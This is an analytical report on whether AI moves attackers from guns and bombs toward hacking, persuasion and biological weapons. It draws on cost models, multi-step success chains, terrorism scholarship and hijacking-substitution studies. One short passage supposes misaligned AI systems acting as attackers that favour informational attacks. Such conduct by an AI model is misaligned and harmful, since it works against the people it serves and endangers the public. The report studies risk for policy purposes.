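# Does AI shift threats from physical weapons to information and biology?

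## What it would mean for threats to shift

A common claim is that as AI systems grow more capable, people who want to cause harm have less need for guns, bombs and other physical weapons, because it becomes easier to hack a hospital, deceive an electorate or release a disease. Researchers in AI safety, terrorism studies and arms control have each addressed parts of this claim, and they disagree about it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from people using the word "shift" to mean different things.

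### Kinds of attack

The United Nations' *Conventional arms and the arms trade* describes conventional weapons as devices, other than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, that kill or injure mainly through explosives, kinetic energy or incendiaries. Tanks, landmines and rifles all fit this description. For this report, armed drones, kitchen knives and a lorry driven into a crowd also count as conventional weapons, and leaving a bomb in a market counts as a conventional attack.

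An informational attack works through data or belief. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's records for ransom are attacking data, so this is a cyberattack. Someone who circulates a fake video of a massacre to raise a mob is attacking belief, by persuasion or deception. Evidence about hacking is poor evidence about persuasion, so the two need separate accounts. Calling persuasion a weapon also stretches the word. *Killer Apps* (2024) notes that weapons traditionally let humans apply violent force, then argues that a class of "AI weapons" that manipulate and deceive may soon emerge.

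A biological attack is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm, as in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, but contagious agents do. Unlike bombs, these agents copy themselves, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that a small release can therefore grow into a worldwide calamity.

Biological weapons also belong to an older grouping, CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In 1948 a United Nations commission listed much the same four as weapons of mass destruction, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction*, 1979). Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are neither conventional nor informational nor biological. One example is the nerve gas sarin, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo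 released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A general shift from conventional weapons to these three types would support at most the first half of the claim, that threats are moving away from physical weapons.

These categories are based on how an attack works, not how many people it kills. Scale would make a poor rule. *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*, published by The Trench, notes that "weapons of mass destruction" has no definition in international law and that popular usage stretches the term to cover explosives and missiles. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) finds a strong case for counting swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction. Such a swarm is still conventional under the rule used here, however many people it kills. A hacked car that runs down pedestrians is harder to classify. It counts here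 as a cyberattack because the attack works through data, even though the injuries come from the physical impact of the car.

### Substitution, addition and amplification

Suppose a militia that bombs ten police stations a year acquires an AI system that is good at hacking. If the militia then bombs four stations and spends the rest of its time on online extortion, that is substitution, in which attackers use one kind of attack less because another has become cheaper or more effective. If it continues all ten bombings and takes up extortion as well, that is addition. If the AI system helps with the bombing, so that ten attacks become fifteen or each one kills more people, that is amplification.

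A shift away from physical weapons implies substitution, in which threats from information and biology replace physical ones. If AI only adds new threats, the police remain as exposed to bombs as before, and if it amplifies existing weapons, the physical threat grows. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous participant who saw amplification in the war between Russia and Ukraine and put the additional casualties from AI-enhanced drones there at somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000. Such a wide range from one person is weak evidence of the number of casualties, but the example does show AI being used to strengthen physical weapons.

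### Three measures that can come apart

A shift could be a change in a threat type's share of attempted attacks, of the harm attacks actually do, or of expected catastrophic harm. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so a very unlikely event can account for much of the total if it would do enough harm.

These measures can change independently. In a hypothetical country, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 80 with conventional weapons and 20 by hacking. The conventional attacks kill 200 people a year and the hacking kills nobody. Each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a conventional attack that kills 10,000 people and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a biological attack that kills a million. Each of these two risks adds 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose AI then changes one of these figures at a time.

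| What AI changes | Conventional share of attempts | Conventional share of deaths in an ordinary year | Conventional share of expected catastrophic deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Hacking becomes cheap: 320 attempts a year, up from 20 | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Hacking becomes deadly: the same 20 attempts now kill 200 people | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| A biological catastrophe becomes ten times likelier | 80% | 100% | 9% |

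When hacking becomes easier, the conventional share of attempts falls from four fifths to one fifth, but attackers still make 80 conventional attempts a year and still kill 200 people. A share can fall simply because other attempts have been added, so totals matter as well as shares.

In the biological case, conventional weapons drop from half of the expected catastrophic harm to about a tenth. Even at the new probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand years would pass without a catastrophic biological attack, so nobody in the country could detect the change or rule it out by counting past attacks. Biology now accounts for 100 expected deaths a year, while everyday conventional attacks still kill 200, so the threat with the worst possible outcome need not cause the most expected deaths.

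Deaths are only one unit, of course. Counted in money, hacking might have looked serious from the start.

Real assessments make the same distinction. Broekaert and Clarke, who study innovation in the Islamic State, find that AI raises the severity of worst-case scenarios but only moderately raises that of likelier ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened at large scale, while AI-assisted biological attacks have not. He still worries more about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better hope of keeping up with them.

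### The 2018 report

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which did not predict that one kind of threat would replace another. The paper built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 and covers only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. It starts with general properties of AI systems and examines what each would do for an attacker. A system is efficient if it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it complete the task many more times. AI systems may also outperform any human, they can put distance between attacker and victim, and their software spreads easily.

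Brundage and colleagues inferred from these properties that AI would expand existing threats. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster tailors a message to one recipient. Tailoring takes skilled labour, so fraudsters have had to choose between a few convincing messages and many crude ones. If AI does the research, more people can mount the attack, each of them can mount it more often, and victims who were once not worth the trouble become worth targeting. They also gave a psychological reason to expect this expansion: an attacker who feels less empathy for the victim, and who expects that nobody will trace the attack, may be more willing to carry it out.

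*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, also predicted new threats. Attackers could use AI to do things no team of humans could, such as choosing a flight path for every drone in a swarm, or they could exploit flaws in the AI systems that defenders rely on. The report expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

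None of these changes requires attackers to give up the methods they already use. "Expansion" covers what this section calls addition and amplification. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* treats physical security as one of its three domains, alongside digital and political security, and one of its hypothetical scenarios has a cleaning robot carry a hidden bomb up to a finance minister. Biology has no domain of its own. Amodei was one of the paper's 26 authors, and the prominence of biology in his essay eight years later gives some idea of how much the concern has shifted.

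### Uplift, tacit knowledge and threat models

Arguments about biology in particular depend on uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's performance over what they could do with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers therefore compare a group that has access to a model with a group that does not.

Developers use the same idea to set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will strengthen safeguards. One developer's framework sets its threshold where a model gives a non-expert "material uplift" toward a CBRN weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the framework never specifies how much uplift counts as material.

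If an attacker succeeds with probability p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, uplift can mean either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀. A threefold increase could take the attacker from 1 chance in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, or from 20% to 60%, so we can tell very little about the danger from the ratio without knowing p₀.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A novice can follow a written bread recipe and still end up with a bad loaf. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates knowledge-based uplift, which helps someone describe an attack, from "real uplift", which helps someone carry out the work at the bench. Real uplift is much harder to show, because the AI system has to convey skills that usually take years of practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares,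 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that uplift exists but mainly affects digital tasks, although it also cites an analysis according to which the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated.

A threat model describes who might attack, by what means, through which steps and with what consequences. An attacker has to complete every step, so if AI doubles the chance of success at one step but a later one remains nearly impossible, the whole attack remains nearly impossible. Threat models have blind spots, and critics dispute whether current ones neglect conventional weapons. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the broader worry that fixing threats one at a time gives a false sense of protection when the whole technical environment is changing.

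### Who is attacking

The answer may well differ among individuals, organised groups, states and AI systems acting as attackers themselves. Chan and colleagues describe how biological uplift varies among human attackers. A lone individual mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but is still limited by their own expertise and practical skill. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. A state gains less in relative terms because its scientists are already capable, but even a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms because the state has specialist staff and advanced laboratories to apply it. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate danger because they can bypass the checks that stop everyone else.

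States also have armies, so AI's effect on conventional weapons matters too. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the most consequential military uses of AI are narrow systems for jobs such as recognising targets, often in cheap unmanned craft that destroy far more expensive equipment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, matter less on this account. If that is right, AI could push lone attackers toward biology and governments toward more and better drones.

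*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists misaligned AI systems, whose goals diverge from what people intended, alongside malicious humans as a possible source of mass harm. Software can send messages and run code directly, but it needs people or machines to fire a gun. An AI attacker might favour informational attacks for that reason alone, regardless of how easy expertise is to obtain.

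### The main positions

Amodei argues that AI shifts the gravest danger to biology, because biological threats could cause very great destruction and are difficult to defend against.

A shift could also mean that AI moves harm to cyberattack and persuasion. *Killer Apps* argues that AI moves harm to persuasion. In a June 2026 post, Amodei gives part of the argument for cyberattack, warning that frontier models could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure.

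A third camp thinks AI mainly strengthens conventional violence, as Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, based on interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram.

The last position is that AI makes attackers more efficient without transforming the threat. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) take roughly this view in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* So does the Washington think tank CSIS, whose *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects a result that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

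These positions conflict less than they appear to. Amodei's fear about biology concerns expected catastrophic harm, so a decade in which every terrorist used a rifle would not refute it. The warnings about cyberattack mostly concern attempts and damage to systems. The sharpest conflict is between Juelich and Glazzard, because both describe what terrorist groups ordinarily do with AI. Glazzard and colleagues see limited evidence that generative AI significantly enhances what terrorists can do. Juelich's 27 interviewees said that AI had helped Boko Haram use captured weapons, make its bombs deadlier and learn from failed attacks. Their recollections cannot show how the group would have fared without AI, but they are first-hand accounts of a group using AI to get better at the kind of violence it already practised.

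## How attackers choose weapons, and what cheaper expertise changes

Juelich's interviewees described Boko Haram using AI for bombs and captured weapons. Another group might have used it for hacking. To predict what a group will do, we need to understand how attackers choose between methods. Economists treat attackers as buyers on a budget, while scholars of terrorism tend to start from the properties that make a tool attractive to violent groups.

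### Attackers on a budget

The economist Walter Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do. If one type of attack becomes more expensive, a rational group switches to a similar type that now costs less.

An attacker in this model weighs a method's probability of success (p) and the value of the result (V) against the money, time, recruits and risk of prison involved (C), and favours methods for which pV/C is high. The value depends on the attacker. A criminal wants a ransom, a terrorist wants fear and publicity, and a state at war wants a military advantage.

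Suppose AI makes expertise 80% cheaper and changes nothing else. The figures below are invented.

| Attack | Cost before AI | Part that pays for expertise | Cost after AI | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 100 | 10 | 92 | 8% |
| Cyber | 100 | 90 | 28 | 72% |
| Biological | 1,000 | 600 | 520 | 48% |

The percentage fall in a method's cost is 80% of expertise's share of that cost, so the share matters more than the amount spent on expertise. The biological attack saves the most (480), but hacking's cost falls by a larger percentage. A biological attack used to cost 10 times as much as a gun attack and now costs 5.7 times as much. But it has become more expensive relative to hacking, from 10 times the cost of a cyberattack to more than 18 times. It is still the most expensive method by far.

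If both methods were equally likely to succeed, only attackers who valued a biological attack at between 5.7 and 10 gun attacks would switch from guns to biology. Those who valued it more would already have preferred biology, and those who valued it less would still prefer guns. Nobody knows how many real attackers fall in a range like that. Some groups that could not have raised 1,000 can also now afford 520, although a lone attacker with a budget of 100 still cannot.

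Bombs and drones take more skill than guns, so guns don't represent all conventional weapons well. Broekaert and Clarke report that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality toward the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because the group had lost so many skilled engineers. If a bombing costs 100 units and half of that pays for expertise, AI cuts the cost to 60 and makes bombing about a third cheaper relative to shooting. Cheaper expertise could therefore lead attackers to switch from guns to bombs and drones while still using physical force.

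AI may also change what attackers give up to stay hidden. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argues that secrecy takes time away from planning attacks, while communication within a group gives the police something to intercept. A chatbot that replaces a human adviser could ease that trade-off, but it could also leave a record for investigators, so it is uncertain whether AI would make hiding easier or harder.

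### What attackers do with the savings

A fall in price affects a buyer in two ways. The substitution effect shifts the buyer toward whatever has become relatively cheaper. The resource effect, which economics textbooks call the income effect, leaves the buyer with savings to spend on anything, so an attacker who saves money on hacking can use it to buy guns.

Suppose a militia has a budget of 1,000, which pays for five shootings and five cyberattacks a year. AI then lowers the cost of those ten attacks to 600. To isolate the substitution effect, imagine that someone takes away the 400 the militia has saved. Because hacking is now relatively cheap, the militia might choose three shootings and eleven cyberattacks. If it then gets the 400 back, it might add three shootings and five cyberattacks, for a total of six shootings and sixteen cyberattacks, which uses the whole budget.

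Shootings have fallen from half of the militia's attacks to just over a quarter, but there is one more shooting than before because the resource effect outweighed the substitution effect. A militia with different priorities could have kept to three shootings and spent all the savings on hacking, so we cannot predict from the budget alone which a militia will do.

The Slutsky equation, a standard result in microeconomics, sets out what we would need to know. For a small change in the price of hacking, it gives

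ε = σ − αη

Here ε is the percentage change in shootings for each 1% rise in the price of hacking, and σ is the same figure with the resource effect removed. α is the share of the budget spent on hacking, and η is the percentage change in shootings when the whole budget grows by 1%. If σ is 0.3 and η is 1 (again, invented figures), then ε is −0.2 for a group that spends half its budget on hacking, so a 10% fall in the price of hacking leads to 2% more shootings. For a group that spends a tenth of its budget on hacking, ε is +0.2, and the same fall in price leads to 2% fewer shootings. So if a group regards the two methods as alternatives, cheaper hacking is more likely to displace guns when the group spends little on hacking to begin with, because the lower price then saves it less money.

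Attack methods are often not substitutes for one another. A ransomware gang wants money, for example, and shooting strangers would not bring it any. Methods can also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful, as when ransom payments buy rifles. The models in Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, allow for both substitutes and complements. Statistical tests of substitution, such as those on hijackings after American airports installed metal detectors, examine what happened when one method became harder, so they are only indirect evidence about a technology that makes methods easier.

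Before AI, a single biological attack would have taken the militia's entire budget. After AI, the militia could pay for a biological attack and still carry out five shootings, though the biological attack might fail.

### Why the hardest step matters most

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the yearly risk from a type of misuse as N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and H is the harm a success would do. For biology they divide an attempt into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each:

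P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Each p is the chance that the attacker completes a stage, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. The attacker mostly lacks information at some stages, and lacks materials, equipment or tacit knowledge at others.

An invented attack with only three stages is enough to show how this works.

| | Planning | Design | Laboratory work | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
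| No AI | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| AI gives perfect information | 100% | 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Only the laboratory work gets easier | 50% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 40 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

With perfect information, the attacker still fails 999 times in 1,000, because the product of the probabilities can never exceed the smallest one. This is arguably a small gain for the attacker, but the fourfold increase in risk matters to potential victims. If the attack would kill a million people, raising its chance of success from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds 750 expected deaths per attempt.

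We can now combine the chain with the earlier prices. Suppose a shooting succeeds four times in five. Before AI, an attacker had to value one successful biological attack as much as 32,000 successful shootings to prefer it. With cheaper expertise and perfect information, that figure falls to about 4,500, but very few attackers would value a biological attack that highly. If AI also makes the laboratory work easier, the figure falls to about 45, which changes incentives much more.

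AI does not have to do that work itself. An attacker may have several routes through a stage and needs only one to succeed. Suppose the attacker has a 0.1% chance of doing the laboratory work unaided, a 5% chance of getting a hired laboratory to do it and a 5% chance of getting it done in an automated one. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.999 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 10%, the figure in the table's last two rows. They may not be independent, since a customer check that stops the attacker at one company could well stop them at another. Hiring other people also creates witnesses. Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to acquiring materials and releasing an agent, and warn that a model with only one route for each of these stages understates the risk.

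They think the physical and practical barriers currently limit attackers, but that biological design software and automated laboratories are weakening those barriers, so the chain argument is only temporarily reassuring and must be rechecked regularly. Checking it is difficult because none of the indicators they review specifically measures the release stage. They also don't estimate P for biology. Nobody has observed enough attacks to correct a wrong guess, whereas estimates for cyberattacks can draw on breach reports and test ranges.

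Even experts who agree on the form of the calculation can get very different answers. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which reports two estimates of how many Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes. One expert started with roughly 100,000 academic biologists, filtered them by skill and equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. The other started with 400,000 to 700,000 people, added a filter for long unsupervised access to a laboratory, and arrived at 40 to 70. Moderate disagreements, mainly over how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice the work, multiplied into a gap of more than a hundredfold.

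### Who gets through, and whether partial help counts

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a model of this kind to ask who would be behind a biological attack. They assume that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, but that powerful actors are more likely to complete each step. In their model, a powerful actor is the most likely perpetrator of an attack, because most weak actors fail at one of the steps. If the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

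A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of passing any step, and 10 experts each have an 80% chance. If an attack takes six steps, we should expect 0.01 successes among the amateurs and 2.6 among the experts. If it takes two steps, we should expect 100 successes among the amateurs and about 6 among the experts. An AI system that takes over whole steps could therefore change which people are dangerous, as well as how many attempts succeed.

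This result has become part of a dispute about regulation. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses ESM3, an AI model that works with proteins, using a chain of seven steps that starts with the intention to attack. The paper argues that a biological tool can add to real-world risk without affecting the whole chain by itself. It estimates that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps easier, which it calls a subjective judgement, and cites Sandberg and Nelson for the point that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain.

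The probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so making one step certain raises the overall probability of success. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. Making four of seven steps easier matters a great deal if the hardest step is among them, and much less otherwise, so the number of steps a tool affects is a poor measure of the danger.

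The same arithmetic explains why hacking is different. A cyberattack can also have many steps, but most of them take place in software, where an AI system can help directly. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it has about a 3% chance of succeeding overall. If moderate help raises each step to 80%, the overall chance rises about tenfold, to 33%. A shooting has few steps, most of them easy. If it has two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it already has an 81% chance of success, and even help that made success certain would increase that chance by less than a quarter.

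### Hard to make, or not worth making

Biological attacks may be rare because they are difficult or because few attackers want to carry one out. If few attackers want to, easier access to expertise would change much less.

Olvera argues that biological weapons are hard to make and work badly as weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or decide when it will spread, and would struggle to conceal a vaccination campaign to protect their own side. For almost any practical goal, she writes, a bomb, gun, chemical weapon or cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI does lower some barriers to biological weapons, but it helps equally with planning and logistics for the alternatives. In the cost model, if AI cuts the cost of every method by the same proportion, relative prices don't change, so there is no substitution effect, only a resource effect that makes every kind of attack more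 affordable.

*how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. On that view, AI could matter enormously by giving the means to people who already have the motive.

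The two positions assign different values to V. If V is low for nearly everyone, halving the cost of a biological attack creates few new attackers. If many people place a high value on mass death and only the difficulty stops them, easing the hardest step could lead to many attempts. The past rarity of biological attacks fits both positions. Al-Qaeda is some evidence that demand exists. It put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but, according to Glazzard and colleagues, has yet to show a serious operational capability. But one determined organisation does not show that many others would try. Olvera's argument is weakest for attackers who want indiscriminate death, because someone with no side to protect and no particular target may not care that a virus is uncontrollable. She acknowledges that new kinds of actors could emerge,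 and that robotics and automated laboratories could lower the competence an attacker needs.

### What violent groups look for in a tool

Terrorism scholars often begin with what a tool lets people do. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers to an animal or person that can use it. A tree, for example, offers food, an escape from predators or a view. A tool's affordances may have nothing to do with what its designer intended. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA began to use in its bombs a pocket timer sold to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out.

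Glazzard and colleagues tell that story in their May 2026 article and ask what generative AI lets terrorists do that they could not do before. They note that affordances, the uses a tool offers, can be hidden, like the timer's, or false, when a tool seems useful but is not. A chatbot that confidently gives a would-be attacker the wrong answer would offer a false affordance.

Two existing lists can help judge which affordances terrorists will actually exploit. One comes from the criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, who argue in *Outsmarting the Terrorists* that governments should reduce the opportunities for attacks, in part by controlling the tools and weapons that terrorists use. Their acronym for the qualities that attract terrorists to a weapon is MURDEROUS, which stands for multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and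 safe. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin has a similar list. She expects violent groups to adopt technologies that are cheap, accessible, simple, mature, commercially available, effective, useful for several purposes, and easy to carry, conceal and customise.

Most of these criteria concern how hard or risky a weapon is to get and use, or how likely an attack is to succeed. Relatively few concern how much damage a successful attack does, so a kitchen knife can score well. Guns meet nearly all the criteria in places where shops sell them. Hacking tools are easy to conceal and relatively safe for the user, but they seldom destroy anything physical. A pathogen could be extremely destructive and easy to hide, but it does badly on "reliable", "obtainable", "uncomplicated" and "safe".

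The criteria in both lists are unweighted, so we can't tell from them how much destructiveness would make up for poor reliability. An apocalyptic cult might care about little except destruction. Glazzard and colleagues caution that nobody has empirically tested and validated either framework and that several of the criteria are open to challenge. The lists reasonably summarize what violent groups have tended to like, but using them to forecast the choices of a group with new abilities is riskier.

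### The case that AI will not transform terrorism

Glazzard and colleagues condense the 19 criteria into capability, availability and effect. On capability, they accept that generative AI makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper. They see this mostly as a gain in efficiency, because terrorists could already study targets online with ordinary tools. They find no evidence of terrorists using AI to aim radicalising messages at susceptible individuals, and little evidence that attackers could realistically turn a chatbot's answer into a new method of attack. They expect chemical, biological and radiological weapons to still require a great deal of skill.

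AI does best on availability. Many systems are free or inexpensive, and people can use them without training. But access is uneven. Only 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet in 2025, although both countries face severe terrorist threats.

Their doubts about effect mostly concern persuasion. People filter what they read through existing beliefs and social ties, so more propaganda doesn't necessarily bring more recruits. Followers may also lose respect for a group if they think a machine wrote its message, particularly if the movement values religious authority. Everyone else now has the same tools too, and Glazzard and colleagues draw on Herbert Simon's observation that attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. In the cost model, AI lowers the cost of producing a message, but if it does so for everyone, each message is likely to reach fewer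 people, and some of the gain disappears.

Glazzard and colleagues also argue that terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but still prefer to attack with what is cheap and close at hand. Officials have repeatedly warned about more exotic dangers. President Obama said in 2009 that acts of terror might come from "a few key strokes on the computer", but the researchers say that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They worry that speculative warnings divert money and attention from more likely attacks and can lead to disastrous policy. Fear of terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

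This is a persuasive argument against assuming that terrorists will use a capability just because it exists, but it covers only terrorists. Glazzard and colleagues say that AI-assisted cyberattacks by hostile states or organised criminals could be far more likely and more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism. Threats to society as a whole could therefore shift heavily toward cyberattack even if their scepticism about terrorists is right.

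Terrorists could adopt AI quickly without adopting the most exotic weapons it might help with. If they favour technologies that are cheap, simple and available, they should favour AI, which is all three, and Glazzard and colleagues largely concede that it is available. But they could use it to plan conventional attacks such as shootings. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used new consumer technology in this way. Broekaert and Clarke describe how he used smart glasses for reconnaissance and rented an electric truck, which he then drove into people.

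The reply is stronger if AI changes how a weapon scores on the lists. A patient AI adviser may make a complicated weapon uncomplicated, and an automated laboratory might one day make it reliable as well. Evidence may also be lacking mainly because it is early, rather than because AI makes little difference. Broekaert and Clarke describe a four-phase pattern in which groups experiment clumsily, refine the technology, achieve a breakthrough and then face countermeasures. They quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admits he dismissed early concerns about drones. Analysts had pictured terrorists trying to copy American military aircraft, but the Islamic State instead adapted small drones to its own purposes.

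### What each theory predicts

The entries below show what each account implies for the next few years if AI keeps making expertise easier to obtain. They are inferences from the theories, except for the affordances row, which mostly follows Glazzard and colleagues.

| Theory | Conventional attack | Cyberattack | Persuasion | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model | Falling share of attempts, but perhaps a rising total; bombs and drones gain on guns | Largest increase in attempts | Much more of it, since skilled labour is a large part of the cost | Within reach of more groups, but a worse buy than before relative to hacking |
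| Chain of steps | Little gain for shootings, more for bombs that take skill | Large gain, because AI can help at most steps | Large gain in output, limited by how many people pay attention | Low success rates until hands-on work gets easier, then a sharp rise |
| Affordance theory | Remains the terrorist's usual choice, with AI as an aid to research | Little from terrorists; possibly much more from states and criminals | Early adoption, modest effect | Remains rare |
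| MURDEROUS and Cronin's list | Remains attractive | Attractive to those who can achieve their aims without physical damage | Attractive, because the tools are cheap and simple | Unattractive until it becomes reliable and simple |

Terrorist hacking is a better test than biology, which is hard to use because every row allows for a long period without attacks. If lack of expertise was the main obstacle and hacking serves a terrorist group's aims, the cost model implies that the group should take up hacking as it gets easier. If terrorists keep bombing and shooting while criminals and states do the hacking, then lack of skill probably wasn't what kept terrorists from hacking.

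## What terrorists and states chose before capable AI

The cost model assumes that attackers switch methods when one becomes easier or harder relative to the others. Economists tested this against terrorist attacks from the 1970s and 1980s and found that it broadly holds, but those terrorists switched between conventional types of attack. Biological attacks and hacking barely appear in the record, and why they are so rare matters if AI is about to make both easier.

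### Metal detectors and embassy walls

Before 1973, the world averaged more than 16 hijackings a quarter. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January that year, and airports elsewhere soon followed. This made hijacking much harder but left kidnapping and assassination about as easy as before.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used this change to look for substitution. They took quarterly counts of each type of attack by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988 and combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts each count from the recent counts of every type, so it can pick up a tendency for kidnappings to rise after hijackings fall. Intervention analysis adds a switch for each policy, set to 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. In outline:

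yₜ = a + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₖyₜ₋ₖ + czₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the list of attack counts in quarter t, a is a list of constants, each A is a table of numbers linking past attacks to present ones, zₜ is the policy switch, and eₜ is the unexplained remainder. The list c gives the immediate change in each type of attack when the policy starts. The eventual change can be larger, because each quarter's attacks affect the next quarter's. With one type of attack and one past quarter, the eventual change equals c/(1 − A). If a policy immediately prevents 6 attacks a quarter and A is 0.5 (invented figures), the quarterly count eventually settles 12 below its old level.

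The economist Todd Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that the introduction of metal detectors coincided with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. Threats and incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings, so they look more like complements to hijackings than substitutes for them.

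After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers outside their secure compounds. Sandler thinks society lost more from these assassinations than it would have lost from the attacks that the fortifications prevented.

A variable that marks the introduction of metal detectors in early 1973 also captures anything else that changed then. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, which had been a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to return or prosecute them, so metal detectors may not explain the whole fall in hijackings. Other studies find the same pattern. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a review of five of them, which together estimate that tighter airport security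 led to about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period. The combined change was not statistically significant, which is consistent with complete substitution but also with a modest net rise or fall in attacks. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so their evidence partly overlaps.

Attackers do switch methods, and they seem to pick new ones close to what they already know. People who had planned to hold hostages on a plane could hold them in a building. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders and Sandler also found terrorists moving from small bombs and incendiary devices to larger, deadlier bombs. Neither change required expertise in microbiology or programming.

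AI would make attack methods easier, which could also free up terrorists' resources. Sandler argues that policies that cut those resources work particularly well because they should reduce every kind of attack. By the same reasoning, a technology that saves terrorists money could increase every kind of attack.

### Why guns and bombs stay popular

Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to CSIS. The remainder includes arson, knife and vehicle attacks, so it doesn't show how common biological attacks and hacking were.

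Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, tested whether a group's size and goals explain how it divides its attacks between guns and bombs, across more than 350 terrorist organisations. A gunman runs more risk than someone who plants a bomb and leaves, so a group with few recruits has reason to avoid guns. Guns are also more precise, so a group that wants to police a town needs them. They found that both size and goals affect the choice, although militias and groups whose goals cross national borders did not fit the theory.

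An AI adviser would not change a group's goals, and it can't replace a gunman who has been killed or arrested. If a group's size and goals drive its choice of weapons, easier access to expertise should change that choice less than the cost model predicts. There is also a lot of variation around the average. *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007) examined a random sample of incidents and found significant differences in how versatile weapons are and in individual groups' technology strategies.

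Changing methods carries its own risks. CSIS points out that a new type of bomb that fails to explode embarrasses the group and wastes scarce time and money, and that testing gives intelligence agencies more chances to notice. We could add these risks to the cost model as a one-off switching cost. A group would then keep its old method until the savings from a new one exceeded that cost.

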